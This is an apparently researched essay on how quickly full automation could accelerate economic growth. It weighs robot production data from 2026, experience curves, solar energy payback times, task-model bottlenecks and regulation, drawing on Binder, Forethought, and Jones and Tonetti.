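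To compare this with the transition model, we need the total number of robots made. In the next table, we assume that output rises smoothly from 200,000 a year and keeps growing at the same rate in 2031.

| Humanoid output per year at the end of 2030 | Total made in 2028–2030 | Total made in 2028–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | 2–3 million | 4–8 million |
| 5–10 million | 4–8 million | 13–28 million |

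Doubling the amount of physical work would take 12.5 million robots, which would have to arrive by about the beginning of 2032 to match the transition model's estimate of 4.3 years. In the lower scenario, the world would not have that many until six months to a year and a half later. In the higher scenario, enough would arrive in time only if the United States received a large share of the world's robots, most of which would probably come from China. In Binder's model, robots also replace the existing workers, which would take another 12.5 million.

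Robot production could therefore add a year or more to the first doubling if full automation arrived while the robot industry was still small. This rough comparison could be wrong in either direction. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that help to build more robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves. But if each robot did the work of two people instead of four, the economy would need twice as many robots.

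### Deliveries in 2026

So far, humanoid shipments have roughly kept to the six-month trend, although the counts differ. For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) reported 19,100 shipments worldwide, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). Yet a Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The three worldwide counts imply that shipments were between 3.7 and 5.3 times those of a year earlier, a doubling every five to six months.

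Reuters (2026), in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, explains that the IFR leaves out consumer and military humanoids. This helps explain why the IFR's count for 2025 is less than half of the 16,000 in the Epoch AI study. The safest way to measure growth is to follow one organization's count over time.

Counterpoint's figures suggest that growth is slowing a little. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, bringing the total so far in 2026 to over 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). To stay on the six-month trend, they would have to ship 64,000 for the year, or about 26,000 in the last quarter. Counterpoint's own forecast of more than 50,000 for the year looks easy to reach. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000, which Reuters reported in September, now looks out of reach on this count, since manufacturers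 would have to ship 52,000 in three months.

Company targets need similar caution. The Chinese manufacturer UBTECH raised its 2026 target for its Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, but Counterpoint Research estimated that it delivered around a thousand humanoids of all models in the first half. Tesla and Figure AI, two of the best-known American developers, each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The market leader, AgiBot, is producing on a larger scale in China. It had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to company figures in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

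Dividing the revenue the same article reports for AgiBot in the first half, almost $300 million, by the 9,700 humanoids it shipped gives a rough price of $31,000 each. That is close to Binder's $30,000, but it isn't the cost of a robot that could replace a factory worker, because AgiBot also earns money in other ways and many of its humanoids are small models for shows and research.

Forecasts for 2030 are far below the demand-shock scenario. IDC (2026) expects shipments of more than 510,000 robots, close to the limit set by the present supply of reducers, while Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Shipments would have to double every 14 months to grow from 50,000 in 2026 to IDC's figure.

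### What the robots do

Most humanoids still don't do the kind of work assumed in growth models. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and collecting AI training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Another 19% went to services such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together received about 4,000 robots. Eastmoney attributes most of the third-quarter growth to parks, shops and other public places.

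Reuters reports that pilot projects in carmakers' plants use between a few and a few dozen robots. The IFR says in a press release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), that most current applications are specialized and often need a person to control the robot remotely. Humanoids in Chinese factories are only about half as efficient as people, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. If they also produce half as much per hour, a robot working around the clock would replace about two full-time workers, not Binder's four.

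Counterpoint Research's earlier report, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. That would be an abrupt rise from 18% in the first half of 2026, and much better evidence of an approaching robot economy than another doubling of total shipments.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates growth through conventional manufacturing from growth in which robots build robots. It calculates that humanoids would have to multiply by 73.5% a year, or double every 15 months for 25 years, to equal the human population by 2050. Shipments are now growing faster than that, but through conventional manufacturing. Tesla and Figure AI plan to use robots on their own production lines. The share of the work those robots take over will show more directly than shipment growth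 whether robots can build robots without people.

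## How much faster better technology could make it

The estimates so far mostly assume that production methods stay the same, but companies chose those methods to save on expensive human labor. Companies in an automated economy would choose different methods even without new inventions, and the effect of that change is the easiest to estimate. Further gains depend on how much producers learn as they build more. The shortest published doubling times, of days or weeks, rely on comparisons with animals and on designs that nobody has built.

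### Known methods chosen for cheap labor

With plants running around the clock and construction delays included, Binder's model grows at 0.68 a year and doubles in about twelve months. Some of its capital, such as offices, shops and payroll departments, is there for human staff who would no longer be needed. When he removes that capital, growth rises to 0.88 a year and the doubling time falls to nine and a half months. Most of the saving comes from office and commercial buildings. Removing this capital is the most reliable of his changes, though parts of the estimate are guesses, such as the tenth he takes off the cost of vehicles and factory buildings because they would no longer need driver's cabs, bathrooms and parking.

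AI could also run ordinary plants more like the best ones. Binder assumes that half of the gain from this would only save labor, which adds little to growth once labor is cheap.

Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could matter more. Each year, a machine costs its owner roughly its price times the sum of the interest rate and the depreciation rate. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 20 years, while a lighter one that does the same work costs $60 and lasts five. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs $10 a year and the light one $15. At 60%, a plausible return in an economy that doubles every year or so, the durable machine costs $65 and the light one $48. Binder estimates that lighter designs alone could raise growth from 0.68 to a little under 0.85. But the limits on how light each kind of capital could get came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and no measurements support them.

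Robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8% of today's wage, so companies would also use more labor and less specialized machinery. In Binder's calculation, half of all industries cut their other equipment per unit of output by more than half. This effect is very uncertain because economists have measured how companies respond to small wage changes, whereas here the cost of labor falls by more than 90%.

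### Why older methods could grow faster

The maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because manufacturers replaced workers with machines. Suppose an old steel mill needs $1 of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, and a modern one needs $2 but employs a tenth of the workers. The modern mill makes cheaper steel when wages are high, but the old mill is better when labor costs almost nothing, because it takes one year instead of two to produce steel worth as much as its equipment.

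Binder therefore lets his model choose among American production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He treats each year's economy as an island that has to use its own construction and services, so a 1972 aluminum smelter must use 1972 builders and law firms. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminum, but only 97 of the 398 industries make goods comparable enough to trade. The 2017 island makes all the robots and computers. The model mostly selects the oldest methods for heavy materials and 1987 methods for machinery.

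This table includes construction delays and the cost of robots and computing.

| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without provision for human staff | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with better management, lighter equipment and more robot labor | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| No provision for staff, with older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
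| Older methods for all 97 goods, with better management and lighter equipment | 1.69 | 4.9 months |

Binder's central range for growth is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The lower half of this range has better support. Even his most optimistic assumptions about lighter equipment raise growth only to 1.84 a year. The last row also compares many machines by their inflation-adjusted value, which is much less reliable than comparing tonnes of aluminum. Input-output tables also leave out pollution, which might rule out some of the older plants.

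The range of 1 to 2 per year for the growth rate assumes that people reinvest everything. With the saving rule used earlier, the growth rate falls to between 0.6 and 1.3 per year, and the doubling time is 6.5 to 14 months.

Energy is a bigger obstacle. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* estimates that growth, ignoring delays and provision for staff, would be 1.15 a year with today's fuels but only 0.48 if today's solar panels supplied the power.

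### Experience curves

Machines should also get cheaper as producers gain experience. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported a regularity that *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes as an equal percentage fall in labor per aircraft with every doubling of cumulative output, the total number built so far. Researchers have since found similar experience curves for the cost of many products. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) writes the relationship as a power law:

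unit cost = starting cost × (cumulative output / starting cumulative output)^(−α).

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), so halving the cost takes n = 1/α doublings. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) uses a 20% fall in cost per doubling for Wright's aircraft. Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution* gives about the same figure for solar panels. At that rate, α is 0.32 and halving the cost takes about three doublings.

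One explanation for the power law is that producers learn by running into problems. They solve the common problems early, while rare ones turn up only after much more production. Each further percent saved therefore requires producing more units than the last.

Forethought used experience curves to estimate how growth would accelerate. It reasoned that robots would multiply twice as fast if they became twice as easy to make. It found no trustworthy data for robots, so it collected figures from other industries.

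| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The figures for the whole economy, agriculture and chips are based on cumulative research spending instead of units produced, so they apply to robots only if research spending doubles whenever the number of robots does.

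A rough check gives a similar result. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year, which halves them in 1.4 years. If output of humanoids doubles every six months, as it has since 2022, costs halve about once every three doublings of output. But new manufacturers and cheaper designs may account for much of the fall.

### How quickly growth could accelerate

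Suppose the doubling time starts at T and halves after every n doublings. The first n doublings take n × T years, the next n take half as long, and so on:

n × T + n × T/2 + n × T/4 + … = 2 × n × T.

All further doublings, however many, would fit within this time. If T is one year and n is three, the total is six years.

| Doublings completed | Years taken | Output, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
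| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 64 |
| 9 | 5.25 | 512 |
| 12 | 5.6 | 4,096 |

If costs fell smoothly rather than in steps, the total would be 4.3 years. Output can't become infinite, so the calculation implies that some limit would stop the acceleration within a few years. How soon depends heavily on T and n. If T is one year, the total is two years when n is one and ten years when n is five. If T is 2.2 years, the earlier estimate after consumption, and n is three, the total is 13 years.

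Forethought also estimates how fast robots could double by the time they reached the earth's energy limit. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the earth powered humanoids as efficient as human bodies, which use about 100 watts, there could be 100 trillion of them. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 at the time of the calculation, so production could grow by a factor of a billion. In the middle case, that much growth would shorten the doubling time from a year to a few hours. In the aggressive case, the doubling time would fall to less than a second, which is absurd and shows that extrapolating this far is unreliable.

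The factor of a billion is too large for the economy as a whole, because the world already has many power plants, steelworks and buildings, even though it has almost no robots. The same 5% of sunlight is about 550 times the world's present energy use, which is enough for roughly nine doublings, or more if machines become more energy-efficient. Nine doublings would cut the doubling time from a year to about six and a half weeks if n is three, or to three and a half months if n is five. Forethought acknowledges that factories or infrastructure with a less favorable experience curve could hold back growth.

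### Doubts about learning

Slow learning in one part of the economy could limit how much better technology speeds up growth. Structures make up about half of the capital in Binder's model. If their cost never fell, halving the cost of all other capital would raise growth by about a third, rather than doubling it as halving the cost of all capital would. Even if all other capital were free, growth could only double. Growth would then stop accelerating after a few doublings, so learning rates from narrow industries such as chips or solar panels can't be used for a whole economy.

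Experience may also lower costs by less than the curves suggest. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that production usually grows so smoothly that a fall in cost due to experience looks the same as one that comes with the passage of time. In a simple curve, the effects of research are also attributed to production. Whether experience or something else lowers costs hardly matters for ordinary forecasts, but it matters a great deal if production suddenly starts to double every year.

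The Second World War is a better test because production rose abruptly. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites research which found that experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in the cost of military products. If only half of a 20% saving per doubling comes from experience, n rises from about three to six, and the total in the calculation above rises from six years to twelve. The time trend would still lower costs, but it would have little time to do so when output doubles every year.

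AI could speed up research as well as production. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and thinks the technology they develop would change production more radically than growth itself would. In the comments on Forethought's note, readers argued about whether superintelligent AI would learn faster at every stage or get only a one-time advantage. Davidson, a co-author of the note, suggested that learning ten times as much from each robot would let the economy reach a given doubling time with a tenth as many robots, after which growth would follow the same curve as before. A reader replied that better engineers can sometimes skip trial and error. Modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge at the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand. Davidson accepted that AI might keep improving a product after human engineers had stopped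 making progress.

More intelligence doesn't make every experiment faster, though. If a new machine has to last a year, engineers may need most of a year to find out whether it does, and by then the economy could have doubled. Forethought also expects some research that needs large physical facilities to wait for the industrial explosion itself. Cheaper equipment doesn't necessarily shorten construction delays either. So I wouldn't be surprised if the doubling time halved once or twice, but I'd need much stronger evidence to expect it to keep halving on schedule.

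### The energy needed to make more energy

Physical limits can rule out some of the fastest estimates. The energy payback time of a power system is the time it takes to produce as much energy as its construction used. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy powered by such panels could grow by at most 10% a day.

Today's solar panels at large sites take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them. Producing their materials more efficiently could shorten that time only so much, because the best iron and aluminum plants already use at most about twice the theoretical minimum energy. Using less material would save more. Most of a panel's mass protects it during decades of outdoor use, and an economy that doubles every few months has little need for panels that last 25 years.

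With help from Claude, Binder designed a solar panel to last one year. It is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which robots would roll out on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. Each layer is only half a micrometer thick. A square meter of film weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it averages about 40 watts over day and night, so it takes a little over a day to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

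Cables, converters and batteries add to this. With iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometers of transmission, the payback time is 10.4 days, and the electrical equipment takes almost two-thirds of the energy. The factories also take energy to build, and this matters more in a fast-growing economy because each factory has had less time to produce anything. For this system, the daily growth rate g satisfies

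10.4 × g + 154 × g² = 1.

The first term covers the energy used directly in making the system, and the second covers the energy built into the factories. The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Adding the time for processing materials and building factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. The table gives all the results in days.

| Solar power system | Energy payback | Doubling time with factories | With factories and delays |
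|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| Sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Doubling takes between about ten days and a month, even with up to twelve days of transport between steps in the supply chain. If factories needed as much capital as today's, rather than the smaller amount Binder assumes, the bottom system would double in 32 days before counting delays.

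These figures are the shortest doubling times such power systems would allow, and the rest of the economy could be much slower. In Binder's model of current technology, making energy free raises growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Machine tools and steel then become the main constraint. Binder thinks mining and smelting could speed up enough to keep pace with the new solar power system. He doesn't estimate how fast an economy could reproduce chips, robots and vehicles, which have longer supply chains and could well be slower to reproduce.

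Nobody has built the system. Panels that combine perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but no company makes them on a large scale. A catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only a few hundred hours. Claude estimated how much material the factories would need and how long they would take to build.

Scaling up would bring further problems. Supplying the world's present 18 terawatts would take at least 450,000 square kilometers of film, about the area of Sweden. At 100 terawatts, two and a half doublings later, the system would need more iodine and cesium than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply more iodine, and Binder thinks a design without cesium should be possible. The film also contains lead and wears out after a year, so robots would have to collect and recycle it on an enormous scale. The design is good evidence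 that a one-year energy payback is not a permanent limit, but I would not use it to predict a doubling time of weeks.

### Fruit flies, rats and very small machines

Forethought's other argument for very short doubling times comes from biology. It uses animals with brains for the comparison because bacteria, some of which double within hours, are too simple to compare with an industry that can make anything. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks.

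These animals prove that complicated physical systems, including ones that sense their surroundings and move around, can copy themselves that fast. An industry might not be able to. A fly doesn't make machine tools or computer chips, nobody knows how to give it arbitrary instructions, and it eats food that other organisms have already made. Algae are a fairer comparison because they collect their own energy, and the fastest-growing ones double every couple of hours. But they can't generate electricity, build large stable structures or send energy over long distances.

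Forethought first described doubling times of days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. When a reader objected that evolution doesn't find the best possible design, Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Engineers might build machines that double faster than flies, or they might find that anything capable of rebuilding a whole economy has to reproduce more slowly.

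One reader proposed starting with a thousand engineered insects weighing a milligram each. If they doubled every two days, they would reach the mass of 10 billion 100-kilogram robots in 100 days. They would then merge and transform into large working bodies, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. The arithmetic is right, but the insects would have to eat well over a billion tonnes of food. Davidson also pointed out that metamorphosis changes a single organism rather than combining millions, and that larger and more sophisticated animals generally reproduce more slowly.

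Smaller machines are a less exotic way to speed up production. The engineer who estimated that a machine shop could copy its equipment in about a year also calculated that many industrial processes run five times as fast at one-fifth the size. Together with other improvements, this cut the estimated doubling time to about five weeks. Each product would have only 1/125 of the normal mass, so the small factories would eventually have to build full-sized ones. The rule about speed doesn't apply to ovens and electric motors, and the estimate hasn't been checked with an industry-by-industry calculation like Binder's.

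Nanotechnology would speed up growth much more. Forethought expects it to be the last stage of an industrial explosion, with machines that assemble products from individual atoms. Small machines have more surface for their volume, so they can take in materials faster relative to their mass. But they would still need energy, and Binder argues that a nanotechnological economy that stores power overnight and sends it across a country would take weeks to double. If it could do everything locally, energy alone wouldn't rule out a doubling in several days.

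That claim concerns only energy, not whether anyone could build such machines. Some people discussing Forethought's note doubt that general-purpose nanotechnology is feasible. Living cells show that molecular machines can reproduce, but they make a narrow range of materials under gentle conditions, far from what an economy needs. Until researchers demonstrate a nanomachine that can copy itself and make useful industrial products, doubling times of days have much weaker support than Binder's four to eight months.

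## What changes if some work cannot be automated

All the doubling times so far assume that machines can do every task production needs. Many economists expect AI to raise growth by a few percentage points at most, even if it keeps improving quickly. They think people will still have to do some of the work for decades, and that this will limit how fast everything else can grow. How much it would slow growth depends on how much work is left, how many people could do it, and how long machines need to take it over.

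### Why earlier inventions did not speed up growth

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all automated work during that time without raising the growth rate, though they may have kept it from falling. He adds, in an article summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

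Jones explains this with weak links, which are tasks that limit total output no matter how much other work gets done. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Similarly, a company that could design phones instantly would still have to manufacture and sell them. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and Jones calculates that an unlimited supply of it would make Americans only about 2% richer.

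In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about what to expect from AI that can do most human work. Clancy, an economist, expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops need time to grow, and drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress. Some jobs leave no written record for AI to learn from, so a robot might have to learn them as slowly as a human apprentice. Many people also prefer live performers and human teachers. Clancy thinks no single obstacle could prevent explosive growth, but that together they probably would.

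Companies also take a long time to reorganize around a new technology. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, gives the example of hand-operated telephone switchboards, which automatic machines took nearly a century to replace. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect delays but a weaker one to expect permanently slow growth. Binder notes that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

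### The task model

Economists describe weak links with a task model, in which output combines the amounts x₁, x₂ and so on of many different tasks:

output = (w₁ × x₁^r + w₂ × x₂^r + …)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weights w add up to one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, producers use only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on it. Every task is essential if σ is below one. If σ is one or more, an unlimited supply of a single task would make total output unlimited, which is hard to believe of any real task.

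Suppose production consists of 20 equally important tasks, each done by 5% of the workforce, and machines take over 19 of them and can do them in unlimited amounts. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the last task limits total output. If the 95% of workers who lost their jobs don't work elsewhere, output doesn't grow at all. If they all move to the last task, it has 20 times as many workers, and output can grow 20-fold, or about 4.3 doublings.

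With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. The 19 automated tasks then add almost nothing to the sum in brackets, because one divided by a huge number is almost zero. If the workers stay put, the last task contributes 1/20, so output can grow at most 20-fold. If they move to the last task, it contributes 1/400, so output can grow at most 400-fold, or 8.6 doublings. For other elasticities below one, the limit is 20^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay put and 20 times that if they move.

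| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if workers stay put | Ceiling if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Moving workers to the tasks that can't be automated matters more than the exact elasticity of substitution between tasks. It also lets output grow at nearly full speed until it is close to the ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, machines that do 100 times as much of each automated task raise total output 83-fold if the workers have moved, but only 17-fold if they haven't.

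Clancy uses the same reasoning to explain why a century of automation left growth steady. If machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, the freed workers can move to the remaining tasks, making each team 1% larger. But new ideas get harder to find, and if each task needs 1% more work every year, the two effects cancel out. Growth can speed up only if machines take over tasks much faster than before, or if they take over all of them.

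### How strongly tasks hold each other back

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of 0.3. The studies cited in the paper on how easily machines in general can replace workers give values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those figures include the effect of companies automating new tasks, so the elasticity between fixed tasks should be lower. The share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if the elasticity were below one. But those computers helped with particular tasks, and AI that can do almost any task might behave differently.

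The elasticity matters a great deal for AI that can do only office work. For tasks that account for a share s of spending, an unlimited supply multiplies output by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

provided nothing else changes. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive labor to be a third of GDP and calculate that an infinite amount of it would raise GDP by only 18%. Jones's later article assumes that it makes up half of all inputs and gets 19%, according to Conversable Economist. The two results are so close because the later calculation evidently uses a lower elasticity of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) also attributes to Jones's recent work.

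In these calculations, the former office workers are idle. If physical labor and capital each account for another third of GDP, and the former office workers take physical jobs and double that workforce, the gain in output rises from 18% to about 48%. If companies also double the equipment for physical work, output reaches 2.4 times its original level. Without robots, this large increase would happen only once.

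If AI could never do a quarter of all tasks, output could still grow up to 16-fold, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and workers free to move. Besiroglu argues that output could grow by one or two orders of magnitude in this case. A tenfold increase is reasonable, but a hundredfold increase would require an elasticity of 0.7, at the very top of the range of estimates.

### American automation since 1950

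Jones and Tonetti also used the task model to measure how much past growth came from automation. They took official figures for output, labor and capital in American private business from 1950 to 2023, and shorter series for industries such as cars and retail. Because no statistical office records which tasks machines do, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each sector has always needed and to estimate how far companies had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

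Automation makes workers look more productive because the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect alone would have raised the measured productivity of labor by 2.4% a year. It rose by 2.3%, so people hardly improved at the tasks they still did. Better machines must therefore account for nearly all the growth in productivity (output growth beyond what added labor and capital explain). Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

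They then imagined that companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. This would have removed 87% of later productivity growth, or 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered, and the work left to people would have limited productivity growth.

The 87% figure depends heavily on the elasticity. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises above 100% if it is 0.5. The chatbot's estimates matter even more. If companies automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation contributed much. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, put automation's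 contribution at around half of past growth. Jones and Tonetti call their March version preliminary and plan to repeat the chatbot exercise many times.

### Two simulations of future growth

To simulate future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Higher output funds more research, which improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. This feedback makes growth accelerate in both simulations, but much faster in one than in the other.

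In one scenario, machines keep improving at the rate estimated for private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. In another, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income doesn't become infinite if people always have to do some essential tasks.

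By May 2026, Jones had updated both simulations. Growth in the faster one now reaches 13% in 2040, a rate that would double output in less than six years. The slower simulation hardly changed.

The slow result comes from the gradual pace of automation and the low elasticity, not from assuming that some work will always need people. Jones and Tonetti tried versions in which machines eventually do every task and versions in which they never do the last 3%, and in the first simulation growth is almost the same either way for 75 years. If 1.7% of the remaining human tasks were automated each year, raising the automated share from 81% to 95% would take almost 80 years, or 32 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%.

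The slow and fast estimates differ on when machines can do each task. Binder assumes that machines can do every task from the start, while Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over tasks one after another, in an order and at a pace based on the past. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has no digital workers who could do many jobs at once, and no mechanism specifically for AI to speed up its own development. Those are serious omissions if AI becomes as general as its developers expect. But adding digital workers to the model would not show when such workers will exist, so it couldn't settle the disagreement by itself.

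Some earlier forecasts were much lower. Jones and Tonetti report that in 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. The same year, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate amounts to less than 1% of additional output, and theirs to about 7%. Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumed AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level for ten years. This objection is stronger now that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Neither estimate was meant to cover full automation, so neither is much help in predicting its effects.

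### Whether freed workers could fill the gaps

Binder's first reply to the weak-link argument is that workers who lose their jobs to machines can do the tasks that machines can't. If people still have to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That figure matches the fixed-proportions example, so it doesn't depend on an optimistic elasticity.

The limit on growth depends on how many people the remaining work already employs. If it employs 5% of the workforce, moving everyone into it allows a 20-fold increase in output, or 4.3 doublings. If it employs a quarter, the limit is two doublings, and if it employs half, one. Not everyone could switch, though. An accountant might learn to install cables within a year, but is unlikely to become a surgeon. If only a quarter of the displaced workers could learn a task that now employs 5%, the limit would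 fall from 20-fold to less than six-fold, or about two and a half doublings.

However, an economy that mainly builds machines has fewer weak links than a whole society. Jones and Tonetti name five kinds of work that people will probably do for several more decades: caring for a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. Building factories requires only the electrical work and perhaps the negotiating. Wiring a new factory designed for robots should also be easier than rewiring an old house.

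The worrying gaps in automation are in industry itself, such as repairing chip factory machines or finding out why a new power plant doesn't work. Few people do these jobs today, which leaves room for many doublings, but the work requires years of experience. Binder's reply is therefore convincing for the first two or three doublings and less certain after that.

### Automating the last tasks in time

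Binder's second reply is that engineers will probably have automated the last tasks before production reaches the ceiling. If production doubled every year, they would have little more than four years to do so. If the first doubling took five to eight years and each later one took 2.2 years, as in the slower estimates given earlier, they would have 12 to 15 years.

A task that holds back the whole economy becomes extremely valuable, so companies would direct their research at it. Coey criticizes Jones and Tonetti for leaving this out of their model, in which new ideas raise productivity across all tasks at once. Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. Growth would then be limited by other things, such as energy.

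Clancy accepts that research follows profit but points out that it always has. Rising wages have made automation more profitable for more than a century, and spending on research has grown greatly, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes around them, while AI that can do anything a person can would automate many tasks at once. He also expects output to jump suddenly when the last tasks are automated, because machines will already have become very productive at everything else.

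The history of self-driving cars supports Clancy's view. Driverless cars completed a desert race organized by the American defense agency DARPA in 2005, but more than 20 years later most driving still needs a person. Besiroglu's view fits recent progress in AI better, since one system now does work that used to require many specialized programs. Binder's argument is plausible for tasks that are merely difficult, but much weaker for tasks that depend on waiting, such as long safety tests, because workers freed by automation can't shorten them and better robots may not be able to either.

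Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and found none decisive. They calculated that if the equipment to replace one worker cost $15,000, a savings rate of 20% would be enough for growth of 30% a year. This assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work. They still put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even, partly because no economist has tested these models outside the range of past experience.

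### Regulation

A law can create a weak link even when the technology works. Clancy lists planning permission, environmental reviews, clinical trials, clearance for autonomous aircraft and licenses for professions from medicine to plumbing. If the law requires a person to inspect every new factory, production can't grow faster than inspections do. Governments could train more inspectors, just as workers freed by automation could fill other gaps. But a legal requirement could remain long after the technical obstacles are gone, because research can't remove it.

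Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation one of the more credible reasons for slow growth. To work, it would generally need lasting cooperation between countries, because falling costs would let more people train powerful AI. Binder expects construction to move to wherever governments allow it, so even an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough unless they also stopped every other country from importing or developing the robots.

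The incentives are large. A country that doubled its output every two years would produce 32 times as much after a decade, while one growing at 3% a year would produce a third more. But Binder goes too far when he says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. Advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, so a few governments acting together could slow everyone else for years. Governments have already shown they are willing to intervene. In 2026, the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

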